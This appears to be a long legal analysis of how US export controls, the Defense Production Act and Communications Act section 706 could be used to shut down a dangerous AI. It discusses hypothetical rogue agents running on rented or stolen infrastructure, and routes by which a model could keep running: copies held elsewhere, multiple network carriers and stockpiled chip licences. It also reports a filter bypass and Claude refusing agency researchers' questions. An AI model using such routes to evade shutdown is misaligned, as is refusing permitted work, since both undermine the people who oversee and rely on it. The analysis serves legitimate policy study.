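The government's best answer is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, officials could argue that access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version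 that computers run, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The analogy works well for foreigners inside the United States but is weaker for users abroad, because sending a runnable program out of the country is an export like any other.

A second theory is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. A working attack on a computer system might qualify, and a user who gets one in an answer has clearly received that information. The theory's weakness is that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their answers to questions about cooking. Rozenshtein argues that to justify this, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous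 answers.

Weights are a much easier case because they are the model itself, so sending them abroad looks like a normal technology export. The Biden administration had put certain weights on the control list in January 2025, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. A new control on weights would have had little effect on the public, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected foreign researchers inside Anthropic, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

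### The two cited grounds, and the evidence

The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order applied worldwide. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the security risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but they knew of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. According to one report, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

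Section 4817 expressly allows Commerce to impose an interim control by telling a person that a licence is required. The question is whether Commerce must first identify the technology through a formal process. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's requirements for interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler partly answered them a month later, when he testified to Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

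The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past the filters, making a "cyber weapon" usable. He said Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in that code. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

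Anthropic had a stake in that result. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, saw the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed that the government had overreacted. The government has not published its own assessment, though Kessler told Congress that it made one and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

Hoefer describes two standards that officials might have been applying. Under the first, they control a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do, and Anthropic's comparison with other models is close to a complete defence. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough by itself, and the comparison is irrelevant. He sees some merit in the second, stricter standard, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and because the standard is easier to administer when officials don't need to know what every other model can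 do. But nearly every leading model has some capability that a government could call sensitive, so this standard would let officials restrict almost any of them.

The argument over remote access would probably be the government's biggest problem in court, and no court is known to have ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block.

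The order worked despite doubts about the law. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same night. Other developers now know what BIS is willing to do. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with its voluntary testing scheme, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in late June at the government's request, without receiving an "is informed" letter.

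### The letters to Nvidia and the chip-design firms

Chip companies had more experience of these letters. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within existing export limits. Five days later officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia stopped shipping, wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on unsold stock and supplies it had agreed to buy, and reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. The government promised in July to grant licences and began issuing them in August, on the understanding that Nvidia would hand over 15 per cent of the revenue.

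In May 2025 BIS restricted sales to China by the three companies that dominate the market for chip-design software. It told Cadence and Siemens on May 23 that they needed licences for China. Synopsys received its letter on May 29, and by the next day it had told staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders. BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2 as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and the companies began restoring access at once.

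Both episodes show that the government can stop a large company's deliveries within about a day by sending a letter. They also show how readily it trades such a restriction away, which might make it harder to argue in a later case that a similar restriction is essential to national security.

The effect on customers was slower. Chinese data centres that had already installed H20s kept using them. Design software is more vulnerable because vendors commonly license it for a fixed term, after which it stops working. A longer ban would have disabled installed copies as their licences expired, without further action by the vendor.

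### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control chips like these even when they never enter the United States. It applies when a foreign factory makes an item using specified American technology or software, or equipment produced with such technology. The item must also be going to a country, company or use that the rule names. Nearly every advanced chip factory relies on American equipment, so in practice BIS can decide who receives most of the world's best chips.

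This proved effective in May 2020, when BIS extended the rule to chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that made the chips in Taiwan, took no new orders from Huawei after the announcement. A grace period let it finish chips already in production, and its shipments to Huawei ended four months later, in mid-September.

BIS can also combine the rule with a letter to a company. In a November 2024 letter, it told TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and TSMC did so within days.

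A separate test covers foreign products with American parts. Under its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security generally has jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of the product's value, or more than 10 per cent for the most heavily embargoed countries. There is no minimum for some advanced computers and chipmaking machines. A foreign firm must still obey its own country's laws, which may require it to keep supplying the product.

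### What a chipmaker can withhold

BIS can stop a chipmaker from exporting new chips, replacement parts and controlled software to a particular customer. ECRA also requires the president to control Americans' support for foreign military-intelligence services, and *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), a BIS rule, implemented such controls. They can apply to an American engineer who repairs a foreign intelligence agency's machines, even if no part crosses a border.

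If someone has smuggled chips abroad, the regulations also forbid anyone who knows of the violation to service, sell or use them. Knowingly running an AI on smuggled chips is therefore illegal under US law, but this is unlikely to deter the operator of a hidden data centre in a hostile country.

Losing support would affect a data centre only gradually. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty processors and their memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would be lost in a year at that rate, leaving more than enough to run a model. Existing driver software keeps working without updates. Some Nvidia programs, such as those for dividing a chip among several users, slow down without a valid licence, but an operator can run AI models without them.

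Nvidia cannot simply switch the chips off. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned it about possible hidden controls in the H20, the company said that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one. It could in theory write an update that disabled them, but the operator would have to install it. An "is informed" letter from BIS bars a firm from exporting without permission, but that power does not let BIS order the firm to send a disabling command to machines it has already sold. BIS also cannot take control of the company, which the Dutch government tried to do with the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

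### Chips that report their location or need a licence to run

BIS could change what future chips can do by granting export licences only for chips with certain features. Some members of Congress want to make one such feature, location verification, compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a similar bill in the House. As introduced, the Senate bill would require exporters of advanced AI chips to build in a way to verify their location, and to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. The bill's current status is unclear.

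The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only that chip holds. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Cheating can add delay and make the chip appear farther away, but it cannot make it appear closer. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers locate their own chips.

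Location checks would help investigators find the machines in Case C, or at least learn that they were missing, but would not stop anything from running.

That would require a chip that depends on continuing permission to run. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, described versions of this idea in 2024. In one design, the manufacturer or a regulator issues each chip a signed digital licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip tracks its use and slows or stops when the allowance runs out, until it receives a new licence. It does not need a constant internet connection, because someone can load the new licence by hand.

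A cut-off order would then be a refusal to renew the chips' licences. If licences lasted 30 days, an AI could keep running for up to a month after the refusal, or longer if its operator had stored licences in advance. Daily licences would shorten the delay, but a failure at the issuing office could then shut down thousands of data centres that no order had targeted. The system would also need protection against tampering by owners, who have physical access to the chips and a motive to alter them, and against theft of the signing keys.

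None of this would affect chips already in use unless their existing hardware could enforce such a licence and their owners agreed to install it. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues found that controls of this kind had no working prototype. A company that started now would need to design and manufacture the chips, then wait for them to replace the current generation. Foreign buyers might prefer a supplier whose chips American officials could not turn off.

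### Cases C, A and B

As with sanctions, the law fits Case C best, where a copy of the weights runs in a foreign data centre. BIS could write to Nvidia and other suppliers the same day to ban further chip shipments, and the foreign direct product rule would extend the ban to many chips made elsewhere, but chips already in the data centre would keep working. If the weights came from an American developer, they may remain under US jurisdiction wherever they go, and each transfer to another operator could then need a licence. But a thief would ignore that requirement, and the regulations would not cover weights the developer had published.

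The machines of an American developer that refuses to stop (Case A) are easy to find, but a letter like the one of June 12 would require the developer only to stop serving foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers because it could not tell who was foreign and was not willing to break the law. A defiant developer could block everyone outside the country, demand proof of citizenship from everyone else, and keep running the model. It could also close the service to the public and use the model for its own purposes, as long as it kept foreign staff away from it. BIS could not cut off its supply of chips either, because selling them to an American firm for domestic use is not an export. Redirecting those chips to another customer would fall under the Defense Production Act.

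Export law would still matter if the developer tried to move abroad. Sending the weights to a foreign server is a transmission out of the United States, and a letter requiring a licence for it would have a much stronger legal basis than the order against Fable.

The agent in Case B runs on rented American capacity, and investigators know of no foreign party. BIS has traditionally treated renting out computing as a service, not an export. In May 2025 it warned that a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows a customer from China or certain other countries will use its chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That warning does not cover an extortion scheme run by an unknown customer.

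A letter from BIS could still lead to a shutdown, as one did in June. If BIS told the company supplying the model that it needed a licence to serve any foreign person, and the company could not quickly establish who was behind the account, closing the account would be the safest response. Closing it would be optional once the customer proved to be American. If the customer had its own copy of the model on the rented machines, the model's developer would have no account to close.

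## The Defense Production Act

An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) doesn't require a foreign threat, foreign owner or export, so the government could use the Act even when the AI and everyone who builds and runs it are American. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and the president can use it without declaring an emergency. But using it to switch off an AI would be nearly the opposite of its usual purpose.

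### An Act with an expiry date

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. They lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not restore them until mid-November. They were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but President Trump signed a stopgap spending law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of that law, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the powers to December 11, 2026. On October 22, Trump used one of them to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

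After December 11, the government can no longer issue new orders to firms or demand information from them unless Congress renews the Act again. The protection from lawsuits for firms that comply and the antitrust protection for voluntary agreements would both be useful in an AI emergency, and *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists both among the sections that do not expire.

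A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would also limit the main compulsory powers to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would add only a small step to a cut-off order, since the president can declare a national emergency with a signature.

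### What the government can order

The government most often uses the Act to place "rated" orders, which a firm must fill before its other customers' orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this as routine in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. In an emergency, Commerce Department rules let the buyer demand an answer within as little as six hours. A firm may normally refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, but Commerce can override either refusal.

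The president may also require any firm he finds capable to accept a contract it does not want. Federal agencies have claimed that this power extends to products the firm does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and did not do so.

The Act's broadest power lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Baker says officials have barely used it since, and describes the wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". An executive order assigns authority over most industrial resources,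 presumably including computing, to the Commerce Department. Energy is assigned separately, and since September 2026 the Interior and Energy departments can each use the Act's energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

Officials can also demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer the Act. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, but his order has since been revoked.

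The Act also lets competitors cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. If rival cloud providers agreed to refuse a customer, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A government-sponsored voluntary agreement would give them a defence and let them plan in advance who would disconnect what. Such agreements are slow to arrange. When Trump authorised the Pentagon to set one up for munitions makers in June 2026, the official responsible said he had been working on it since about September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

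### National defence, penalties and protection from lawsuits

All these powers depend on a connection to "national defense", which the Act defines much more widely than military needs. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure at home, and aid to foreign countries' militaries and critical infrastructure. Stopping an agent that breaks into hospitals and utilities would fit easily. Stopping a developer's model that has not yet harmed anyone is a harder case, although the statute leaves much of the judgement to the president.

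Trump's April 2026 energy determinations mention data centres. They rest on Title III of the Act, which authorises loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply. The determinations may help officials argue that data centres matter to national defence, but they support building more energy capacity, and Title III does not let the government disconnect a customer.

The criminal penalties for wilfully disobeying an order are a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, far less than under IEEPA. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, though the threat of prison might deter its executives. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would risk much larger penalties for contempt.

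For an infrastructure provider, the protection from lawsuits probably matters more than the penalties. The Act shields anyone who complies with an order from liability for damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late because officials had informally asked it to put military work first. A cloud provider that closed an account under a written order would have a stronger defence. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that the provision gives firms immunity but does not oblige the government to reimburse their costs.

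### Can a law for making firms produce make them stop?

The government's best argument uses the allocation power, which lets the president reserve services and facilities for national defence. Computing is a service and a data centre is a facility, so he may reserve the machines an AI runs on, and the AI would then have to stop.

Computing probably counts as a service or a facility under the Act. The Act defines facilities to include most kinds of building and services relating to their use, which would cover data centres and the business of renting space in them. Its definition of services includes work needed to use a "critical technology item". The government already places priority orders for IT services, and Biden's reporting rules treated AI as within the Act. Both precedents weaken the objection a developer could raise, that Congress had steel mills and tank factories in mind.

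It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act lets the government reserve computing power it does not intend to use. Allocating something ordinarily means deciding who gets it. If the government reserved 50,000 processors and left them idle, the AI developer that had been using them would argue that nobody had received anything and that the order was in effect a shutdown order.

The government could reply that allocation orders have stopped businesses before. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed American gold mines that it considered non-essential, so that miners and equipment could go to more useful metals. It acted under a wartime statute with almost the same allocation wording as the DPA. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the DPA to stop firms exporting masks and surgical gloves without its approval. Under Commerce's allocation rules, a directive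 can also require a firm to stop making something, or forbid it to use particular facilities.

The Act can therefore make firms stop, but in both of these cases the aim was to free something scarce for others. Officials closed the gold mines because other mines needed the workers, and they held back masks because American hospitals were short of them, though nobody claimed that gold or masks were dangerous. Commerce's rules reflect the same aim. They reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt civilian supply, and they provide that no firm should have to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Taking all of one developer's computing is hard to reconcile with these rules, although Commerce could amend them.

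The Act also requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. An order covering all advanced chips would probably count as controlling general distribution, but an order about one company's servers may not.

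The argument is much stronger if the government has real work for the machines. During a wave of AI-driven break-ins, it could use them to find weaknesses in hospital networks before the AI did. Advanced computing is in short supply, so a court could accept that it was needed for defence, even if officials were also glad to see the AI displaced.

Alternatively, the government could use its power to set conditions, leaving the machines with the developer on condition that they not run a named model. It would then not need to have its own use for them. The words "upon such conditions" support this, but reading them so broadly would let a president ban almost any use of any building. In the 2026 tariff case, three justices refused to find such a sweeping power in general language, even in an emergency statute. Rozenshtein expects a similar difficulty under the DPA as demands move away from priority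 access to existing products. He also points out that Congress clearly authorised some economic compulsion in the DPA, so the government would start from a stronger position than it had on tariffs.

Even a lawful reservation may not displace the AI, since it covers only the capacity named in the order and a model with copies elsewhere would keep running. An ordinary priority order is weaker still, because the provider can fill it from spare servers without cutting off the dangerous customer.

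A more direct theory treats the shutdown itself as the service and has the government order the provider to perform it. Cloud companies suspend accounts every day, and many colocation operators will send a technician to switch off a tenant's machine at the tenant's request, but none of them sells a customer the service of disconnecting someone else. The provider could therefore reject the order on the grounds that it does not perform that service. If Commerce overrode the refusal, the case would depend on Baker's objection about products a firm does not normally supply.

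### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government came close to testing the Act on an AI developer in February 2026, when it wanted Anthropic to supply more. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the Act.

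Rozenshtein considers two demands Hegseth might have made. If Hegseth wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was requesting the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. Retraining Claude without its built-in safeguards would look much more like making a new product, and requiring it might also compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. A cut-off order avoids both problems with retraining, because it doesn't require anyone to build anything or change what the model says.

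Instead of invoking the Act, Hegseth announced on February 27 that the Pentagon would treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on March 3. It barred the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two procurement laws. Rozenshtein had already noted that calling a company a supply-chain risk contradicts calling its technology so essential that the government must compel access to it.

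Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. In August a federal court in California struck down the one made under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement statute. The court found the designation invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer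 researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority did not require proof of bad intent, though the dissenting judge would have.

Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

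Anthropic did not give in to Hegseth's threat to use the DPA, but it obeyed an export-control letter within hours that June, possibly because the letter was a formal order with immediate effect and the threat never became one. Rozenshtein expected that a company served with a DPA order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a judge to suspend it within days. A few days of compliance might be enough for a cut-off order to achieve its purpose.

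The designation restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy from Anthropic, but it did not forbid anyone to supply the company with chips, servers or power. The September ruling is still useful to a government that wants to act against an AI without proving that its developer meant harm. But the judges were reviewing the government's choices as a customer, and courts may be stricter about an order that controls a company's dealings with everyone else.

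### Cases A and B

The DPA suits Case A, the US developer that refuses to stop, better than sanctions or export controls do. Commerce could send the developer a directive reserving the machines for defence work, or forbidding their use for the model. The developer would probably go to court immediately, and unless the government had real work for the machines, the developer would have a good chance of blocking the order. Officials could not use the Act to seize the building, because its original power to requisition property expired in 1953. If a president seized the site without statutory authority, the seizure would conflict with the Supreme Court's 1952 steel-mill decision, *Youngstown*.

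The government's position is much stronger against the developer's suppliers. It could place priority orders for the chips the developer was waiting for, and the chipmaker would have to deliver them to the government first. This is close to the Act's everyday use, and the developer could not sue the chipmaker for the delay. The orders would slow the developer's expansion, but the existing data centre would keep running. Officials could also try to allocate the site's electricity to other users, but the Energy Department has more direct emergency powers over the grid.

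In Case B, where the agent runs on rented capacity, officials could first demand the provider's records to learn who rents the machines and which other accounts that customer holds. They could then issue an allocation order naming the servers. The provider would probably comply the same day, because it has no stake in keeping the agent running and would be immune from the customer's claim for breach of contract. A court might never consider the legal doubts about allocation unless the customer came forward to contest the order.

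A similar order could make a colocation operator cut off the tenant's equipment. If the agent had also rented machines elsewhere, officials would need a separate order for each host they found. A voluntary agreement would let the hosts compare records and disconnect the agent together, but only if the government had set it up before the attack began.

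## Emergency control of telecommunications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) is the closest thing in American law to a power to shut down a network. It lets the president close communications facilities or put a government department in charge of them. Sanctions, export-control and defence-production law do not ordinarily permit such a takeover. But Congress wrote section 706 for telephones, telegraphs and radio, and the part that covers cables applies only during a war or the threat of one.

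### What section 706 allows

Three subsections contain the main powers, and each has its own trigger.

| Subsection | Trigger | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers put essential defence messages first |
| (c) Radio | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | Suspend or change communications rules for equipment that emits radio waves, close radio stations, or let a government department use or control them |
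| (d) Wire | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Suspend or change the rules for wire communication, close any wire facility, or let a government department use or control it |

The priority power is almost useless for a cut-off order, because putting defence messages first would displace an AI's traffic only if the cables had no room for both. Subsection (b) serves the opposite purpose, making it a crime to obstruct communications by force in wartime and letting the president use troops to keep them open.

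If a government department uses or controls a facility, the government must pay the owner just compensation. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest of what would be just. The section does not provide compensation for a closure, so a company whose lines the president had shut would have to argue that the closure was a taking of its property that requires compensation under the Constitution. Subsection (a) protects carriers that comply from liability, but (c) and (d) do not. A carrier sued for disconnecting a customer could still argue that the law required it to.

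The penalties are old and small. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000. An individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to 20 years for someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The president needs no approval from Congress before acting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy directs the use of the wartime powers once the president has issued instructions. The powers over wire communications end six months after the war or threat of war ends. The statute lets Congress end them earlier by a resolution that the president cannot veto, but the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* makes it doubtful that such a resolution would have legal effect.

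### How presidents have used it

President Wilson took over the country's telephone and telegraph systems in the summer of 1918, under a separate law that has since expired. He put the Postmaster General in control but told the companies' managers and employees to keep running the systems. The same approach would be sensible for a modern network, since officials would not know how to operate it.

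President Roosevelt invoked section 706 on December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, in an order on the use and control of radio stations and on priority for communications. President Truman revoked the order in 1947. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by a telecommunications lawyer, wrongly claims that no president has ever invoked the section.

Congress added the wire power in January 1942. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) explains that several thousand independent telephone companies existed, and that the military might need a particular line too urgently to negotiate a contract. The committee said no agency planned a general takeover. No president is known to have used either power to close an internet network.

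### Is the internet "wire communication"?

The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection, together with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A fibre-optic cable easily counts as a similar connection, so an internet carrier's cables and routers probably qualify. An internet exchange, where networks exchange traffic, probably qualifies too because it only forwards traffic.

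A cloud company's private cables between its own data centres are a slightly harder case, because the company is not a public carrier. But subsection (d) applies to "any facility", not only to carriers as (a) does. The 1941 committee also mentioned thousands of miles of private wire owned by companies in other businesses.

A data centre is partly a communications facility. Its routers and cables carry messages to and from the outside, while its processors mostly compute. The president could plausibly shut down the routers and cables, which would disconnect the building. If the power also covered the processors, it would cover almost any office with a networked computer, which is an implausible reading of a law about telephone lines.

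Laura West (2021), a military lawyer at US Cyber Command, argues in *Building Cyber Walls* against applying the section to the internet. She says that internet traffic fits better among "electronic communications", which Congress has treated separately from wire communications, and that the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) interpretations support this. The FCC has changed its position on the internet several times, but in January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that broadband is an "information service", which the FCC can regulate only lightly.

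That ruling weakens the president's power to suspend FCC rules, because it leaves no rules to suspend, and his power under (a), because a broadband company may not be a "carrier" under that subsection. It has less effect on his power to close a wire facility. The government has the better argument there, because that power does not depend on any FCC rule and an information service still travels over cables.

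West's objection about the trigger is stronger. She points out that most cyberattacks will not amount to a state or threat of war. But Reissman, in *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, reports a warning from Matthew Conaty, a former FCC official, that the Act never defines "war", that a president might extend the term to conflicts in cyberspace, and that judges tend to defer on such questions. An attack on American power stations by a foreign army's AI might well qualify, but an American company's refusal to switch off its own model would not.

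The radio power is much easier to trigger, because any proclaimed national emergency is enough. In 2010 Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, called subsection (c) the only internet kill switch in American law, according to Dark Reading's *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch*. This reading treats nearly every electronic device as covered because it gives off some electromagnetic radiation. But the president can close only radio stations and devices that could serve as navigational aids from more than five miles away. Congress clarified that wording in 1951 because an enemy might navigate by American signals, and servers are no use for navigation. In an emergency short of war, then, the president could probably close the mobile masts and satellite links that serve a data centre, but not its fibre.

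The president might also claim powers that are not in the statute. In 1941 the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* concluded that the president's emergency powers let him control those outgoing messages. The Supreme Court's steel-mill decision eleven years later makes such a claim much weaker within the United States. Executive Functions' *Trump's Struggles With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech* (2026) predicts that the department would read section 706 broadly today, and that opponents would respond with the major questions doctrine, which three justices relied on in the tariff case.

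### The "kill switch" debate, 2009 to 2012

Much of the section's reputation comes from a fight over cybersecurity bills. In 2009 Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe proposed letting the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks and websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). Critics called this a kill switch. The senators then rewrote the bill to require the president to prepare response plans with industry instead, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011).

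In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill to let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose protective measures on critical infrastructure. The measures could last 30 days, or up to 120 with extensions. Philip Reitinger, a Homeland Security official, told the Senate that section 706 already dealt with presidential emergency authority. The sponsors used this argument to present their bill as a limit on a broader power the president already had.

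According to the Senate committee's report on the bill, quoted in Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, the president could take over wire communications and "shut a network down". But the committee doubted that he could order something milder, such as blocking one kind of malicious traffic, or give orders to a company outside the communications sector. Both doubts matter for AI, because a data-centre operator may be outside that sector and the best order would often block only one system's traffic. The government could argue that a power to close a line includes a power to filter it, but the Supreme Court rejected an argument of that form in the tariff case. It would be safer to put a department in control of the line and have the department do the filtering.

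The industry group CCIA fairly objected to the sponsors' case, noting that the bill did nothing to curb section 706, so the president would keep that broader power and gain the new one. In January 2011, Egypt's government shut down the internet during mass protests. The three sponsors condemned the shutdown on February 1 while preparing to reintroduce their bill, according to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011). The 2012 version had no express emergency power, and it failed too.

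These statements are weak evidence of what the law means, because they are the 2010 opinions of an official and a few senators about what an earlier Congress had authorised. The senators were also trying to make their own bill look modest. West finds no sign that Congress as a whole agreed. In 2020 Senator Rand Paul and others introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act to remove the president's emergency powers under the section. It did not pass, and the section was still in force in 2026.

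### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The government also has a procedure for shutting down mobile networks, which relies on the carriers' cooperation. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities feared that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb and cut mobile service in several New York tunnels, though they had no agreed way of doing so. The National Communications System, a federal body that planned for emergency communications, approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 for such shutdowns on March 9, 2006, according to the case page of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC is a campaign group that sued to obtain the document.

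A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's deputy, or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre requests the shutdown. The National Coordinating Center, an office that government and industry run together, checks that the request is genuine and asks questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the carriers in the area, which turn off service. Whoever requested the shutdown starts a similar process to restore service.

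EPIC requested the procedure in July 2012. The San Francisco Bay Area's transit agency had cut mobile service in its stations in August 2011 to disrupt a protest, which made people ask who else could do so. A district judge ordered disclosure in 2013. The department appealed, arguing that publication would help people impersonate officials and defeat the verification steps, according to Midpage (2015). The appeals court sided with the department, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, as EPIC (2016) reported. EPIC received a heavily redacted copy, so the public still cannot read most of the rules for approving a shutdown. The case also confirmed that the department regards the shutdowns as voluntary.

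If a carrier refused, the president could probably compel it under section 706(c), because mobile masts are radio stations. The procedure would have little effect on a data centre that connects by fibre. The procedure's verification step is still worth copying, because a forged order to disconnect a hospital's cloud provider could do as much damage as a rogue AI.

### Disconnecting one data centre

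A large data centre usually buys service from several carriers, whose cables enter the building at different points. Internet routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If one carrier stops listing the data centre's addresses, the other carriers' listings remain, and traffic moves to their cables within minutes. A cut-off order must therefore reach every carrier that serves the building and the provider of any satellite or mobile backup. It must also reach the owner of any private cable, such as a cloud company with its own fibre to another site, because traffic can leave through that site, perhaps in another city.

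West counts over 2,500 internet providers in the United States, about a dozen of which carry most of the traffic. Only a few serve any given site, so the number of firms involved is manageable for one building. Officials still have to identify those firms, and the building's operator is a good place to start because it normally knows which they are.

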